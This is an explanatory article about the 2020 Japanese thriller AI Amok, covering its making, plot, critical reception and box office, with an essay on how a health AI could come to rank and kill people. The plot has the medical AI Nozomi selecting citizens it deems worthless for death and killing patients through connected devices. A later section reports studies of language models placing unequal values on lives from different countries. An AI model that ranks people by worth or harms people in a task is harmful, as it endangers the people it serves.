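# AI Amok (AI Hōkai, 2020): a Japanese film about a medical AI that selects people to die

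## The film, its making and its story

*AI Amok* (AI崩壊, *AI Hōkai*) is a Japanese science fiction thriller about a medical AI that starts choosing which people should die. Yu Irie wrote and directed it, Takao Osawa plays the lead, and Warner Bros. released it in Japan on 31 January 2020. The story takes place in 2030, when the whole country depends on an AI called Nozomi for health care and much else. Nozomi fails and people die. It then begins sorting citizens into those who may live and those it will kill when a 24-hour countdown ends. The police blame Kosuke Kiryu, the scientist who built Nozomi, and he spends much of the film running from them and looking for the real culprit.

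### Script and shooting

The film runs 131 minutes. Naoaki Kitajima planned and produced it, Shoichi Ato shot it, and Masaru Yokoyama composed the music. AsianWiki's database entry translates the Japanese title literally as "AI Collapse" and lists a theme song, "Bokura o Matsu Basho", by a singer-songwriter who performs as AI.

Irie wrote an original screenplay, which The Japan Times called a rarity for a film with this kind of budget. Irie began with smaller films such as *8000 Miles* (2009), about four friends from a provincial town who dream of becoming rap stars. The thriller *Memoirs of a Murderer* (2017) reached a much larger audience, but it was a remake of a South Korean film. It earned about $20 million at the box office, and its composer, its distributor and one of its producers all returned for *AI Amok*, so its success may well have given Irie the chance to film an original story.

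Rintaro Hamaguchi's novel *AI崩壊* (浜口, 2019) is based on the film *AI Amok*. Kodansha published the 300-page paperback in November 2019, more than two months before the film opened.

Irie had long wanted to make an original thriller about the near future, according to *社会のライフラインとなったAIが暴走する近未来を描く『AI崩壊』*, a pre-release preview by the film writer Miki Horiki (堀木). To prepare the script, Irie joined the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's academic association for the field, and spent a year interviewing AI specialists. Irie kept making small corrections until just before shooting and ended with a fifteenth draft. Horiki reports this as hearsay, names none of the specialists and gives no example of a change they prompted, so it is hard to tell which parts of the film come from them. The method fits what Irie told Screen Daily in a later interview about other films, where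 Irie described being better suited to portraying real people and events than to inventing stories, and talking to journalists in search of the next subject.

Irie also wanted to use as few sets and computer effects as possible, and the crew shot the chase in real places all over Japan. In Nagoya they closed an entire underpass and hung a vehicle from a crane for a scene in which a runaway car drops onto the road below. The huge underground passage where Kiryu takes refuge is a real one in Osaka. Horiki also mentions a large cargo ship chartered in Tokyo, a car chase on public roads in Okayama, and a midwinter night shoot at sea off Minamibōsō, Chiba. The grandest interior is the server room that houses Nozomi. MovieXclusive's review, *AI AMOK (AI崩壊)*, guesses that much of the budget went into it.

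### Japan in 2030

The Japan of the film has few children and many old people, and it depends on AI. Horiki describes AI as the country's "fourth lifeline", after electricity, gas and water. Many hospitals and clinics use medical AI, and people wear devices that monitor their health. Household appliances and cars also use AI. Cars no longer need a driver, and passengers who find the empty driver's seat unsettling can have a hologram of a driver put there. Life has become more comfortable, but the gap between rich and poor has widened.

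Other things have hardly changed in ten years. People still read printed newspapers and hand out business cards, and at one point Kiryu uses the details on a card to hack someone.

Nozomi began as a tool for treating the sick and has spread far beyond that. It handles diagnosis, medication and the daily management of people's health, and it holds a file on every citizen. Horiki lists what is in the files:

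- age
- annual income
- family members
- history of illness
- criminal record

Some of this information is clearly useful to a doctor. Income and criminal records matter much less in treating a patient, but they would help someone who wanted to rank citizens by their worth. Nozomi can also act on the information it holds. The Japan Times mentions that people have entrusted it with their bank accounts and home appliances, and the Brussels International Fantastic Film Festival, in a text reprinted by the film database FilmBooster, adds checks on transport. A fault in Nozomi can therefore affect patients, moving cars and bank balances at the same time.

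A company called HOPE runs the system from its own data centre. The company's name is a play on the wife's, since *nozomi* is a Japanese word for hope. According to the Brussels text, Nozomi has taken hundreds of thousands of jobs, and in the film people who have lost their work to AI march on the data centre in protest. The scene reminds Horiki of the Luddites, the English workers who rose against machines during the Industrial Revolution. Irie also placed many old and homeless people among the extras throughout the film. The crowd scenes show what is wrong with the country without anyone having to explain it, and a system that rates people by their usefulness would presumably put many of those in the crowds near the bottom.

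### From a dying wife to a national disaster

Kiryu develops a medical AI in the hope of curing his wife, Nozomi (Nanako Matsushima), who has cancer. *AI AMOK AI崩壊* (2025), a programme note by the Consulate-General of Japan in Auckland for a screening, credits her with creating the system with Kiryu. The government does not authorise the AI in time to treat her, and she dies. The AI is eventually named after her. Kiryu gives up research and moves abroad with their young daughter, Kokoro (Sora Tamaki), to live out of the public eye.

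Accounts differ on when Kiryu leaves. According to The Japan Times, he goes after the system has come online, too late to save his wife. According to entertainment.ie's synopsis, *AI Amok*, he leaves before anyone can use the system, because the authorities rejected it. MovieXclusive's account fits the second version better: after Kiryu quits, his brother-in-law develops the AI further, and seven years later it is part of the country's infrastructure. In either version, Kiryu knows better than anyone how Nozomi began, but has had little to do with what it has become by the time he returns.

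Kiryu's brother-in-law and former research partner, Satoshi (or Satoru) Nishimura, played by Kento Kaku, gets in touch, and Kiryu returns to Japan to accept an award from the prime minister. A reporter asks him whether AI makes people happy. The question comes up again after Kiryu and the audience have seen what the technology can do. Horiki takes Kiryu's second answer to be Irie's own, and takes from the film the idea that people may avoid the worst as long as they keep asking.

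Nozomi breaks down soon after the visit begins. The Brussels text describes the first hours in the most detail. Pacemakers stop, self-driving cars lose their intelligence and cause fatal accidents, and harmless applications become deadly. Its tone is jokey, so its claim that every pacemaker in Japan stops may be an exaggeration, but it does show how the disaster works. People have connected Nozomi to devices that keep them alive, and they die when those devices stop or malfunction.

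Nozomi then starts selecting people to die. MovieXclusive's synopsis gives a 24-hour limit before the killing is due to begin. The Japan Times describes the targets as all those who aren't "pulling their weight", entertainment.ie as people Nozomi considers worthless, and AsianWiki as people it finds unfit to live. The Japan Times's description is the most specific because it implies a measure of what each person contributes, which Nozomi's files on income, illness and crime would supply.

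Kokoro is also in danger. MovieXclusive counts her among the citizens Nozomi has judged a liability. The Japan Times describes a more immediate threat, in which an accident locks her in the server room as time runs out. Her father therefore needs to reach the machine to save her as well as the public. He cannot simply go in and repair it, because the police have by then decided that he is the terrorist who sabotaged it.

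### The hunt for Kiryu

The system Kiryu created fails just as he comes back, which looks bad for him. Makoto Sakuraba (Takanori Iwata), a brilliant investigator with the National Police Agency, leads the hunt. He has his own AI, Hyakume (100 Eyes), which draws on security cameras and car dashboard cameras all over the country. It also has mobile cameras, which a viewer's review on MyDramaList, a fan database, describes as tiny and shaped like flies.

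Hyakume can find a face in a crowd and predict where Kiryu will go next, so running faster or further helps him little. He gets away because he understands this kind of system well enough to work out how the police keep locating him, and he uses that knowledge to hide from them. Like Nozomi, the film's other AI, Hyakume gathers information about everyone and uses it to sort people, though it sorts them by whether they are the suspect rather than by their worth. The police keep trusting Hyakume on the same day that people are dying because the country trusted Nozomi.

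Kyoichi Goda (Tomokazu Miura), a veteran detective from a local station, works in the old way, without the earpiece that nearly everyone else on the force wears. He joins the hunt for Kiryu, but his instinct, trained over many years, brings him closer to the truth, and he begins to wonder whether Kiryu did it. Horiki sees Goda as competing in his own way with the AI, which can locate Kiryu.

Horiki describes the plot as a search for whoever made Nozomi run wild, and in the library summary of Hamaguchi's novel, an unnamed person drives the AI out of control before it starts selecting lives. Marcus Goh, in *‘AI Amok’ gets dragged down by a second Act that runs amok*, a review for the Singapore release of March 2020, writes of a conspiracy behind the breakdown that could doom the whole country, and of a big scene that reveals the villain. The consulate's programme note mentions a "glitch in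 the system", which fairly describes how things look when the pacemakers stop but doesn't fit how the film turns out. The difference matters for deciding what kind of failure the story is about.

The Japan Times also describes a final stand-off with a villain who, according to its review, viewers will recognise at first sight. Goh leaves little doubt that Kiryu wins, and says the ending leaves enough unresolved for a sequel. Neither review gives the villain's name or motive, or explains how the villain gained control of Nozomi or what stops the countdown.

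## How a health system comes to select people for death

A glitch and a conspiracy call for different remedies. If Nozomi is broken, someone can repair it. If it works perfectly towards a bad goal, repairs won't help. If a criminal has taken control of it, the country needs better security and has to identify the right suspect. Looking at the system's objective helps to tell these cases apart. The objective is the goal that people build into the system or give it, and the system uses it to score its options.

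### Malfunction, misspecification and misuse

An insulin pump can harm a patient through value misspecification, malfunction or misuse. In value misspecification, people give a system an objective that differs from what its makers or users want, and the system does harm by pursuing that objective well. For example, a pump programmed to keep a patient's average blood sugar at a healthy level could hit that average exactly while the patient swings between dangerous highs and lows. A system malfunctions when it fails to do what its objective calls for, as when the pump's sensor jams and it delivers insulin to someone who needs none. Misuse is deliberately using a system to do harm, as when a relative who wants the inheritance turns up the dose.

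The patient collapses in every case, so the symptoms alone may not show what went wrong. The categories can also overlap. *AIリスク対策技術* (Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2026), a survey of technical measures against AI risks, lists attacks on AI applications separately from misuse of AI, such as making fakes. Someone who breaks into a medical AI and uses it to kill people is doing both.

### Four patients and two rankings

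The patients in this example are invented. A hospital can treat only one of them at a time. Each will die soon without treatment, and the treatment either works or does nothing.

| Patient | Age | Yearly earnings | Chance of recovery | Years of life gained if it works | Working years left before 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki | 30 | ¥1 million | 0.8 | 40 | 35 |
| Baba | 68 | none (retired) | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
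| Chiba | 45 | ¥4 million | 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Doi | 55 | ¥12 million | 0.6 | 20 | 10 |

If the objective is health, the score is the chance of recovery multiplied by the years gained. If it is economic contribution, the score is the chance of recovery multiplied by the remaining working years and yearly earnings.

| Patient | Expected health gain | Rank | Expected economic contribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
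| Aoki | 0.8 × 40 = 32 years | 1 | 0.8 × 35 × ¥1m = ¥28m | 3 |
| Baba | 0.9 × 20 = 18 years | 2 | 0.9 × 0 × ¥0 = ¥0 | 4 |
| Chiba | 0.5 × 30 = 15 years | 3 | 0.5 × 20 × ¥4m = ¥40m | 2 |
| Doi | 0.6 × 20 = 12 years | 4 | 0.6 × 10 × ¥12m = ¥72m | 1 |

Doi moves from last place to first, and Baba, who has the best chance of recovery, drops from second place to last. Only the formula for the score has changed. Both rankings use the same records and the same procedure, which is to score each patient and sort the scores, so a technician who checked the data for errors and the sorting for bugs would find nothing wrong.

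Only the economic ranking uses earnings, so a hospital that had never collected them could still have produced the health ranking. Nozomi could produce either because its files include income.

Neither ranking gives the hospital a reason to kill Baba. The patient ranked last waits longest, and the order wouldn't matter if the hospital could treat all four at once. If Baba recovered and was sure to live another 20 years, killing Baba would lose those years under the health objective but change nothing under the economic one, because Baba earns nothing either way.

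Baba's death counts as a gain only if someone changes the objective a second time, so that it subtracts what each person costs. Suppose Baba will draw ¥3 million a year in pension and care for 20 years. The country then scores ¥60 million higher without Baba. The objective must also contain no rule against killing, since such a rule would prevent the system from raising the score this way.

A health objective needs such a rule too. Philosophers have long discussed a surgeon who could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. Doing so would increase the total years of life, but almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it.

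The consulate's programme note describes Nozomi as "playing triage with the population", which blurs this difference. Triage sorts patients for care that is in short supply. Nozomi sorts a whole country, including people who have not sought treatment, and the people it ranks lowest die rather than wait longer for care.

### A real ranking that went wrong

Money can determine a medical ranking even if nobody intends it to. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a commercial algorithm that picked out patients in the United States for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the audit used data on 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 White. The researchers found that the algorithm used health spending as a proxy for illness. Sicker patients usually cost more, but less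 money goes to Black patients than to equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores and they missed out on extra care.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those flagged for extra help. With the bias corrected, the figure would have been 46.5%, according to audit data cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. Black patients were only about 12% of the whole sample, so a head count would have suggested that they were doing rather well. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with how ill people were.

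This is a clear case of value misspecification. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the audited algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The mistake was having it predict costs at all, and that could happen without anyone disliking Black patients or tampering with the software.

Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such a proxy earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on 1,024 patient records, about 3% of the data available, with equal attention to Black and White patients. The tool compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as things an algorithm might predict. This small sample was enough to identify which of the three produced the least bias. The result is encouraging, although the researchers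 already knew which answer they were looking for.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm. It repeats their warning that they studied one algorithm at one medical centre and the result may not hold elsewhere. It suggests that staff missed the problem because clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect years of too little treatment rather than good health. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

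### Language models that put a price on lives

People chose the proxy in the hospital case, but a large language model might come to rank lives without anyone choosing a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that such models form value systems during training, and that these systems become more coherent as the models become more capable.

Their method starts with a model making many forced choices between two outcomes. The researchers then fit a number to each outcome, called its utility, so that the numbers predict the choices as well as possible. The fit allows for noise, since a model may not always give the same answer. If the outcomes involve different numbers of deaths in different countries, the utilities give an exchange rate between lives. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives equaled one Japanese life.

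*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that the forced choice produces the hierarchy. Its experiment asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries on two scales. The first had four points and no neutral option, so the model had to choose a side, and it favoured some countries over others. The second had a fifth, neutral point in the middle, and GPT-4o consistently used it to rate the lives as equal.

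This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4o holds a settled belief about what Americans are worth. It is less reassuring about what a model would do in a hospital with one bed and two patients, where answering "neutral" doesn't decide who gets the bed. A model that valued the patients equally could draw lots, so a test that offered a lottery would be more informative than either scale.

Newer results are mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject, so the choices are far from random. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and how the models behave. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's order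 of preference among countries changes with the deployment setting.

A consistent ranking doesn't guarantee a reliable exchange rate either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of people's preferences, such as how much someone would pay for a flight, a hotel or an apartment. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the inconsistencies were large. Predicting a customer's preferences about travel or housing is a different task from stating a preference about lives. Still, the ten-to-one figure depends on amounts as well as order, and the models seem least consistent about amounts. Anyone who wanted to use a model for triage would have to test it in the exact setting where it would be used.

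### What went wrong with Nozomi

Much of the film's publicity describes a malfunction, which fits the first hours of the disaster but not the selection. The consulate's programme note refers to a glitch and "the dangers of human error", and the Japan Foundation's notice for a screening in Phnom Penh, *AI Amok*, describes a system that "suddenly spirals out of control". But to select people, Nozomi has to go through the whole population's records, assess everyone by some standard, divide them into two groups and meet a deadline. A system that had simply broken down would be unlikely to do all this.

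The plot points to misuse of the AI, because a villain and a conspiracy lie behind the breakdown. A conspiracy isn't a human error, so the programme note is misleading on that point too. MovieXclusive says the film's main question is whether technology or mankind is evil. If a person turned Nozomi against the public, the film's answer is mankind, though the reviewer complains that it leaves its questions about dependence on AI open.

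Strictly speaking, little of this is value misspecification, because someone set the objective on purpose. Kiryu wanted to cure people and the public wanted to stay well. The selection serves neither wish, but neither Kiryu nor the public gave Nozomi this objective. The person who did presumably wanted the result. A more careful version of Kiryu's original objective would not have saved anyone, because the culprit could have replaced it just as easily.

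The crime may still involve a smaller misspecification. Even someone who wants to get rid of people they consider unproductive has to turn that wish into a score, using whatever the records contain. Kiryu's daughter Kokoro is on the list, according to MovieXclusive. A child earns nothing and costs a good deal of money, so a score based on present income would put her near the bottom. But she has her whole working life ahead of her, so a culprit who cared about the economy ought to want her alive. The review doesn't explain how Nozomi reaches its verdict on her, and she may be on the list for some other reason. If the score does use present income, though, the culprit has made the same kind of mistake as the makers of the hospital algorithm, by choosing a proxy that doesn't match the goal.

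### Four conditions for the disaster

The film never sets out an argument, but its disaster depends on four premises:

1. One system holds everyone's records.
2. Devices that keep people alive obey that system.
3. Someone can change its objective without detection.
4. Nobody can switch it off in time.

If they all hold, one person can kill a large part of the country, and an honest mistake in the objective could do the same. The film is therefore relevant to value misspecification even though its story is about a crime.

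One objection to the premise about records is that countries usually keep them apart. Hospitals hold records of illnesses, tax offices of incomes and the police of convictions. A medical AI that can't see tax files can't rank patients by income. This separation protects patients only as long as nobody links the files, and there will often be a respectable reason to link them. A bad ranking can also spread without any central file, because hospitals with entirely separate records can all make the same mistake if they buy similar software. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an industry estimate that tools of the kind Obermeyer and colleagues audited are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

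The idea that Nozomi could control life-saving devices is harder to defend. A pacemaker can keep a heart beating without instructions from a data centre. Doctors may want to read its data remotely, but that doesn't require the power to stop the device, and a sensible designer would keep the two functions separate. The best reply is that Nozomi also handles diagnosis and medication. If doctors had got used to following its advice, it could kill by recommending the wrong drug or telling a sick person to go home. The hospital algorithm controlled no devices, and patients still went without care because of its scores. But such harm is slow and uneven, so although it could kill many people over the years, it would not fit the film's 24-hour countdown.

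The plot needs the change to Nozomi's objective to go unnoticed only until Nozomi acts, and the evidence to point to the wrong man afterwards. A well-run system might catch the change earlier, because it logs every change and requires a second person to approve it. Mass death is quite easy to detect, but by then Nozomi has already acted. Goh compares Nozomi with the algorithms of Facebook and Instagram, which seem to change on a whim although people are behind the changes. Users see the results and have to guess at the reasons.

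A more worrying comparison is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns medical staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Staff hadn't recognised how poor it was, because they saw its alerts only one patient at a time. Nobody had tampered with the model, but a small, deliberate change to a system's objective could go unnoticed in the same way. The film's culprit would have been more likely to escape notice by skipping the countdown and having Nozomi give slightly worse care to the people at the bottom of the list.

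The film gives a reasonable explanation for why nobody cuts the power to Nozomi's data centre. Some people die when Nozomi fails, so cutting the power could kill the people it was meant to save. The authorities would have to weigh those deaths against the ones expected when the countdown ends, with little time and poor information. If the devices connected to Nozomi could fall back on their own controls, most of this dilemma would disappear. Somebody could then switch Nozomi off in the first hour, and Kiryu would not have to reach the server room.

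## How critics and audiences received it

Reviewers mostly judged *AI Amok* as a thriller, and found it watchable but too long and too predictable. They spent little time on whether a country could end up with a system like Nozomi. Atsuko Kawaguchi gave it 2 out of 5 in the Japanese film magazine *Kinema Junpo*, James Hadfield gave it 2.5 in *The Japan Times*, and Tay Yek Keak gave it 3 in the Singapore newspaper *Today*. Goh gave it 2.9 on a personal website, which Yahoo Lifestyle Singapore rounded up to 3. The four scores average 2.6, using Goh's original figure.

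### Plot and pace

The most common complaint was that the plot is predictable. Hadfield and Goh both found the villain obvious from early on, and Tay wanted a better surprise at the end than Irie provides. An obvious villain weakens this film more than it would most thrillers, because viewers who have already identified the culprit know that Nozomi hasn't simply broken down, which settles the most interesting question about the AI.

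Goh blames the second act for most of the film's problems. After an exciting start, the film turns into a long chase with a scientist as its action hero, and the AI hardly matters for much of it. Goh finds no tension because the hero is bound to win, leaving only the question of how. Goh would have cut many scenes, and recommends the film at weekday ticket prices but not at weekend ones.

Linus Tee of MovieXclusive had similar complaints. He wrote that the cast spend much of their time indoors, staring at screens and explaining things, and that Osawa covers more ground on foot than Harrison Ford did in *The Fugitive*. Hadfield also found the dialogue heavy with jargon and explanation, but credited Irie with avoiding the excess subplots that weigh down many films based on books.

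The critics disagreed about the ending. Hadfield joked that the final stand-off is mostly standing. Goh found it a little forced, but thought it was well staged and a strong conclusion.

Critics came closest to agreeing that the best part of the film is Kiryu's attempt to outwit Hyakume, the police AI. Hadfield thought the action peaked there, Goh found it charming, and Tee enjoyed the battle of wits. Horiki, who previewed the film for the business site M&A Online, admired how well Osawa conveys the panic of a man out of breath and under constant watch. These scenes depend on the technology, but Tee complained that the film as a whole would work just as well as a mystery thriller without the AI, and Goh said much the same of the other action scenes. Both seem to have wanted the film to spend less time on running and more on its premise.

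Opinions of the cast varied more. Hadfield called Osawa reliably stolid, liked Miura as the old detective, and thought the film wasted Nanako Matsushima, Kimiko Yo and Tina Tamashiro in small parts. Hadfield thought Iwata, as the investigator Sakuraba, seemed to be auditioning to play a computer, but a user review on MyDramaList says Iwata played the part to perfection. Sakuraba trusts a machine to do his detective work, so a stiff performance might suit the character.

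For all these faults, Hadfield found the film snappy and silly enough to be fun, ideally on a plane and slightly drunk.

### The look of 2030

Hadfield compared the film with Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002), in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Both films have a fugitive hero and small insect-like drones, but Hadfield thought Irie had imagined the future less carefully. A self-driving car with gull-wing doors appears alongside technology that belongs to the late 2010s. Tee also saw little sign of how far Japan had advanced with Nozomi's help, apart from the server room and a few scenes with tiny robots.

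Horiki took the opposite view, presenting the film as a realistic and thoroughly researched picture of the near future. Horiki's evidence is mostly about how Irie prepared the film, and it appeared in a pre-release preview meant to interest readers in it. Horiki and Hadfield may both be right, since a year of interviews with AI specialists might improve how a script handles medical data even if the phones still look dated. Neither examines in detail how Nozomi works, though the MyDramaList reviewer raises the practical problem of how the fly-sized police cameras get their power.

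The same reviewer offers a better defence of the dated technology, suggesting that Irie wanted to show present-day life carried forward ten years, with AI added. The world usually changes unevenly, and in 2026 people in Japan still read printed newspapers and exchange business cards. Hadfield joked that the film's most far-out innovation was a woman as prime minister. Sanae Takaichi became Japan's first in October 2025.

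### The reporter's question

A reporter asks Kiryu twice whether AI makes people happy, and critics disagree about whether the film answers the question. Horiki thinks the first exchange gets the audience thinking about where a society full of AI might lead, and the chase then shows them the good and bad sides of the technology. In Horiki's reading, this gives them a basis for judging Kiryu's second answer, in which Kiryu speaks for Irie. Horiki doesn't quote that answer or any statement by Irie that would confirm this reading, and also says that the question has no correct answer.

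Tee thought the film raised questions about people's heavy reliance on AI but never answered them. Goh found it somewhat thought-provoking, though it offered nothing new to science fiction fans. Hadfield called it "as cerebral as a conversation with a Pepper robot", referring to a talking humanoid robot.

Horiki and Tee are discussing slightly different questions. One is whether AI makes people happy, which a character can have an opinion about. The other is how far a country should rely on one system, a practical question whose answer would have to cover things such as backup controls and who may change the software.

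The plot supports Tee on reliance, because defeating the villain leaves people just as dependent on Nozomi, and somebody else could try the same thing the following year.

Irie gives viewers more help in judging whether AI can make people happier. Kiryu's wife dies because the AI isn't available to her, and years later other people die because they can't manage without it. A viewer could reasonably conclude that AI can make people happier as long as they control it and could cope if it failed. But that conclusion offers little guidance to a government deciding what to connect to a system like Nozomi, so Tee's complaint is still valid.

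No AI researchers or doctors in Japan seem to have published a response to the film. The closest thing is Iizuka's *Study of Society where people and AI coexist from Sci-fi Movies* (2020), a preliminary study from the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which Irie had joined while preparing the script. It draws on science fiction films to consider how people and AI might get along, but its abstract doesn't mention *AI Amok*. A University of Bergen database of machine vision in creative works includes the film, with a plot summary copied from IMDb in August 2020, but the entry doesn't assess it.

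### Box office

*AI Amok* opened at number one in Japan. English-language anime sites reprinted the weekly charts from the Japanese film site Eiga.com. For All Anime's *Japan Box Office* (2020) covers the opening weekend, Otaku USA Magazine covers the third weekend, and Crunchyroll's *Japan Box Office* (2020) covers the fourth.

| Weekend in 2020 | Place | Total earned so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 February | 1 | ¥266 million |
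| 8–9 February | 3 | not given |
| 15–16 February | 5 | ¥780 million |
| 22–23 February | 10 | ¥880 million |

The charts rank films by tickets sold that weekend, while the yen figures are running totals. That is why *Cats*, with ¥800 million, ranked second behind a film with ¥266 million.

Film databases often give the film's earnings as about $7.9 million without citing a source. The figure probably comes from the box-office tracking site The Numbers, whose page *AI Houkai* lists $7,932,191 as of 29 February 2020 and an opening weekend of $2.4 million on 346 screens. The total is close to the ¥880 million in the Japanese charts, which was worth about $8 million at the time. The Numbers also lists it as the worldwide total, but counts only Japan. The film had not yet opened in Singapore, so the true worldwide figure must be somewhat higher.

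By late February, *AI Amok* had done respectably by Japanese standards but was ¥120 million short of being a hit. The accepted mark for a commercial hit is ¥1 billion, according to the *Variety* journalist Mark Schilling, quoted in *Japanese Box Office Round-up 2020* (Sharp, 2021). The film had added ¥100 million in the previous week, but its audience was shrinking fast, and by April most Japanese cinemas had closed because of COVID-19. It may have reached ¥1 billion in March or just missed it. Twenty-one Japanese films passed that mark in 2020, compared with 40 the year before.

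The pandemic can't explain much of the early decline, because other films did well in the same weeks. *Wotakoi: Love is Hard for Otaku*, a comedy based on a manga, opened a week after *AI Amok* and had made ¥1.01 billion by its third weekend, compared with ¥780 million for *AI Amok* at the same stage. Sharp notes that films with characters familiar from manga and television dominated the year's Japanese hits, so an original story was at a disadvantage. Irie's *Memoirs of a Murderer*, a remake, had earned about two and a half times as much as *AI Amok*.

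### Audience ratings

Ratings by ordinary viewers range from lukewarm to ecstatic, depending on the website.

| Site | Score | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| AsianWiki | 94 out of 100 | 108 |
| MyDramaList | 7.89 out of 10 | 1 (a single review) |
| entertainment.ie | 58% | not given |
| Plex | 5.3, presumably out of 10 | not given |

AsianWiki's high score comes from 108 people who chose to visit a site about Asian films and then to rate this one, and many of them probably already liked the actors. If the score is a simple average, only about a dozen of them could have given the film 50 or less. Four professional critics averaged the equivalent of 52, so AsianWiki's voters are unlikely to be typical of the people who bought tickets. More votes from the same group of fans wouldn't make the score more representative.

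The MyDramaList score comes from one enthusiast, whose review is titled "AI Let Me Introduce You to Osawa Takao". The Italian version of the page, *AI Collapse*, dates the review to 13 June 2020 and shows that five people found it helpful. The reviewer admits that the film has problems and resembles *The Terminator*, *Minority Report* and the Japanese thriller *Platinum Data*, but values it for making viewers think about their dependence on AI. Tee and Goh noticed the same theme but were less impressed by Irie's treatment of it.

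The scores on entertainment.ie and Plex, a streaming service, are much closer to the critics' scores. These scores may not be independent of each other, because sites like these often take their ratings from a shared database. Plex's description of the film matches IMDb's word for word. General audiences probably liked the film about as much as the critics did, but it is hard to say more without the number of votes.

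### Later showings

*AI Amok* opened in Singapore on 19 March 2020, a week before the government closed the country's cinemas. In a review that month, Goh thought a sequel was unlikely "in the current climate".

The film may also have played at the Brussels International Fantastic Film Festival. FilmBooster credits its synopsis of the film to the festival, and festivals usually write synopses only for films they have selected. But the credit is undated and doesn't confirm a screening, which may not have gone ahead because the pandemic was disrupting festivals when the film was released.

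The evidence for Phnom Penh is better. The Japan Foundation's notice advertises two screenings at a shopping-centre cinema, with Khmer and English subtitles, on Sunday 16 and Sunday 23 January. It doesn't give the year, but 2022 is the only year between the film's release and 2026 in which those dates fell on Sundays.

The Japanese consulate showed the film in Auckland on 8 November 2025 at a free festival held in cooperation with the Japan Foundation. In its programme note, the consulate bills the film as "Totalitarian tech triage!" and compares it to *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology going wrong. Hadfield had made the same comparison in 2020 to criticise the film, writing that Irie had forced a premise worthy of *Black Mirror* into the conventions of mainstream Japanese cinema.

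The organisers of the Auckland screening seem to have chosen *AI Amok* as part of a varied set of Japanese films, rather than because advances in AI had revived interest in it. According to the Consulate-General of Japan in Auckland's *Japanese Film Festival 2025* (2025), four of the six films date from 2020, including a hospital thriller, a drama about a widowed father and a comedy about a daughter who wishes her father dead. The organisers' publicity is the only known writing about *AI Amok* from 2025 or 2026, and there is no evidence that the film has influenced the debate about AI.
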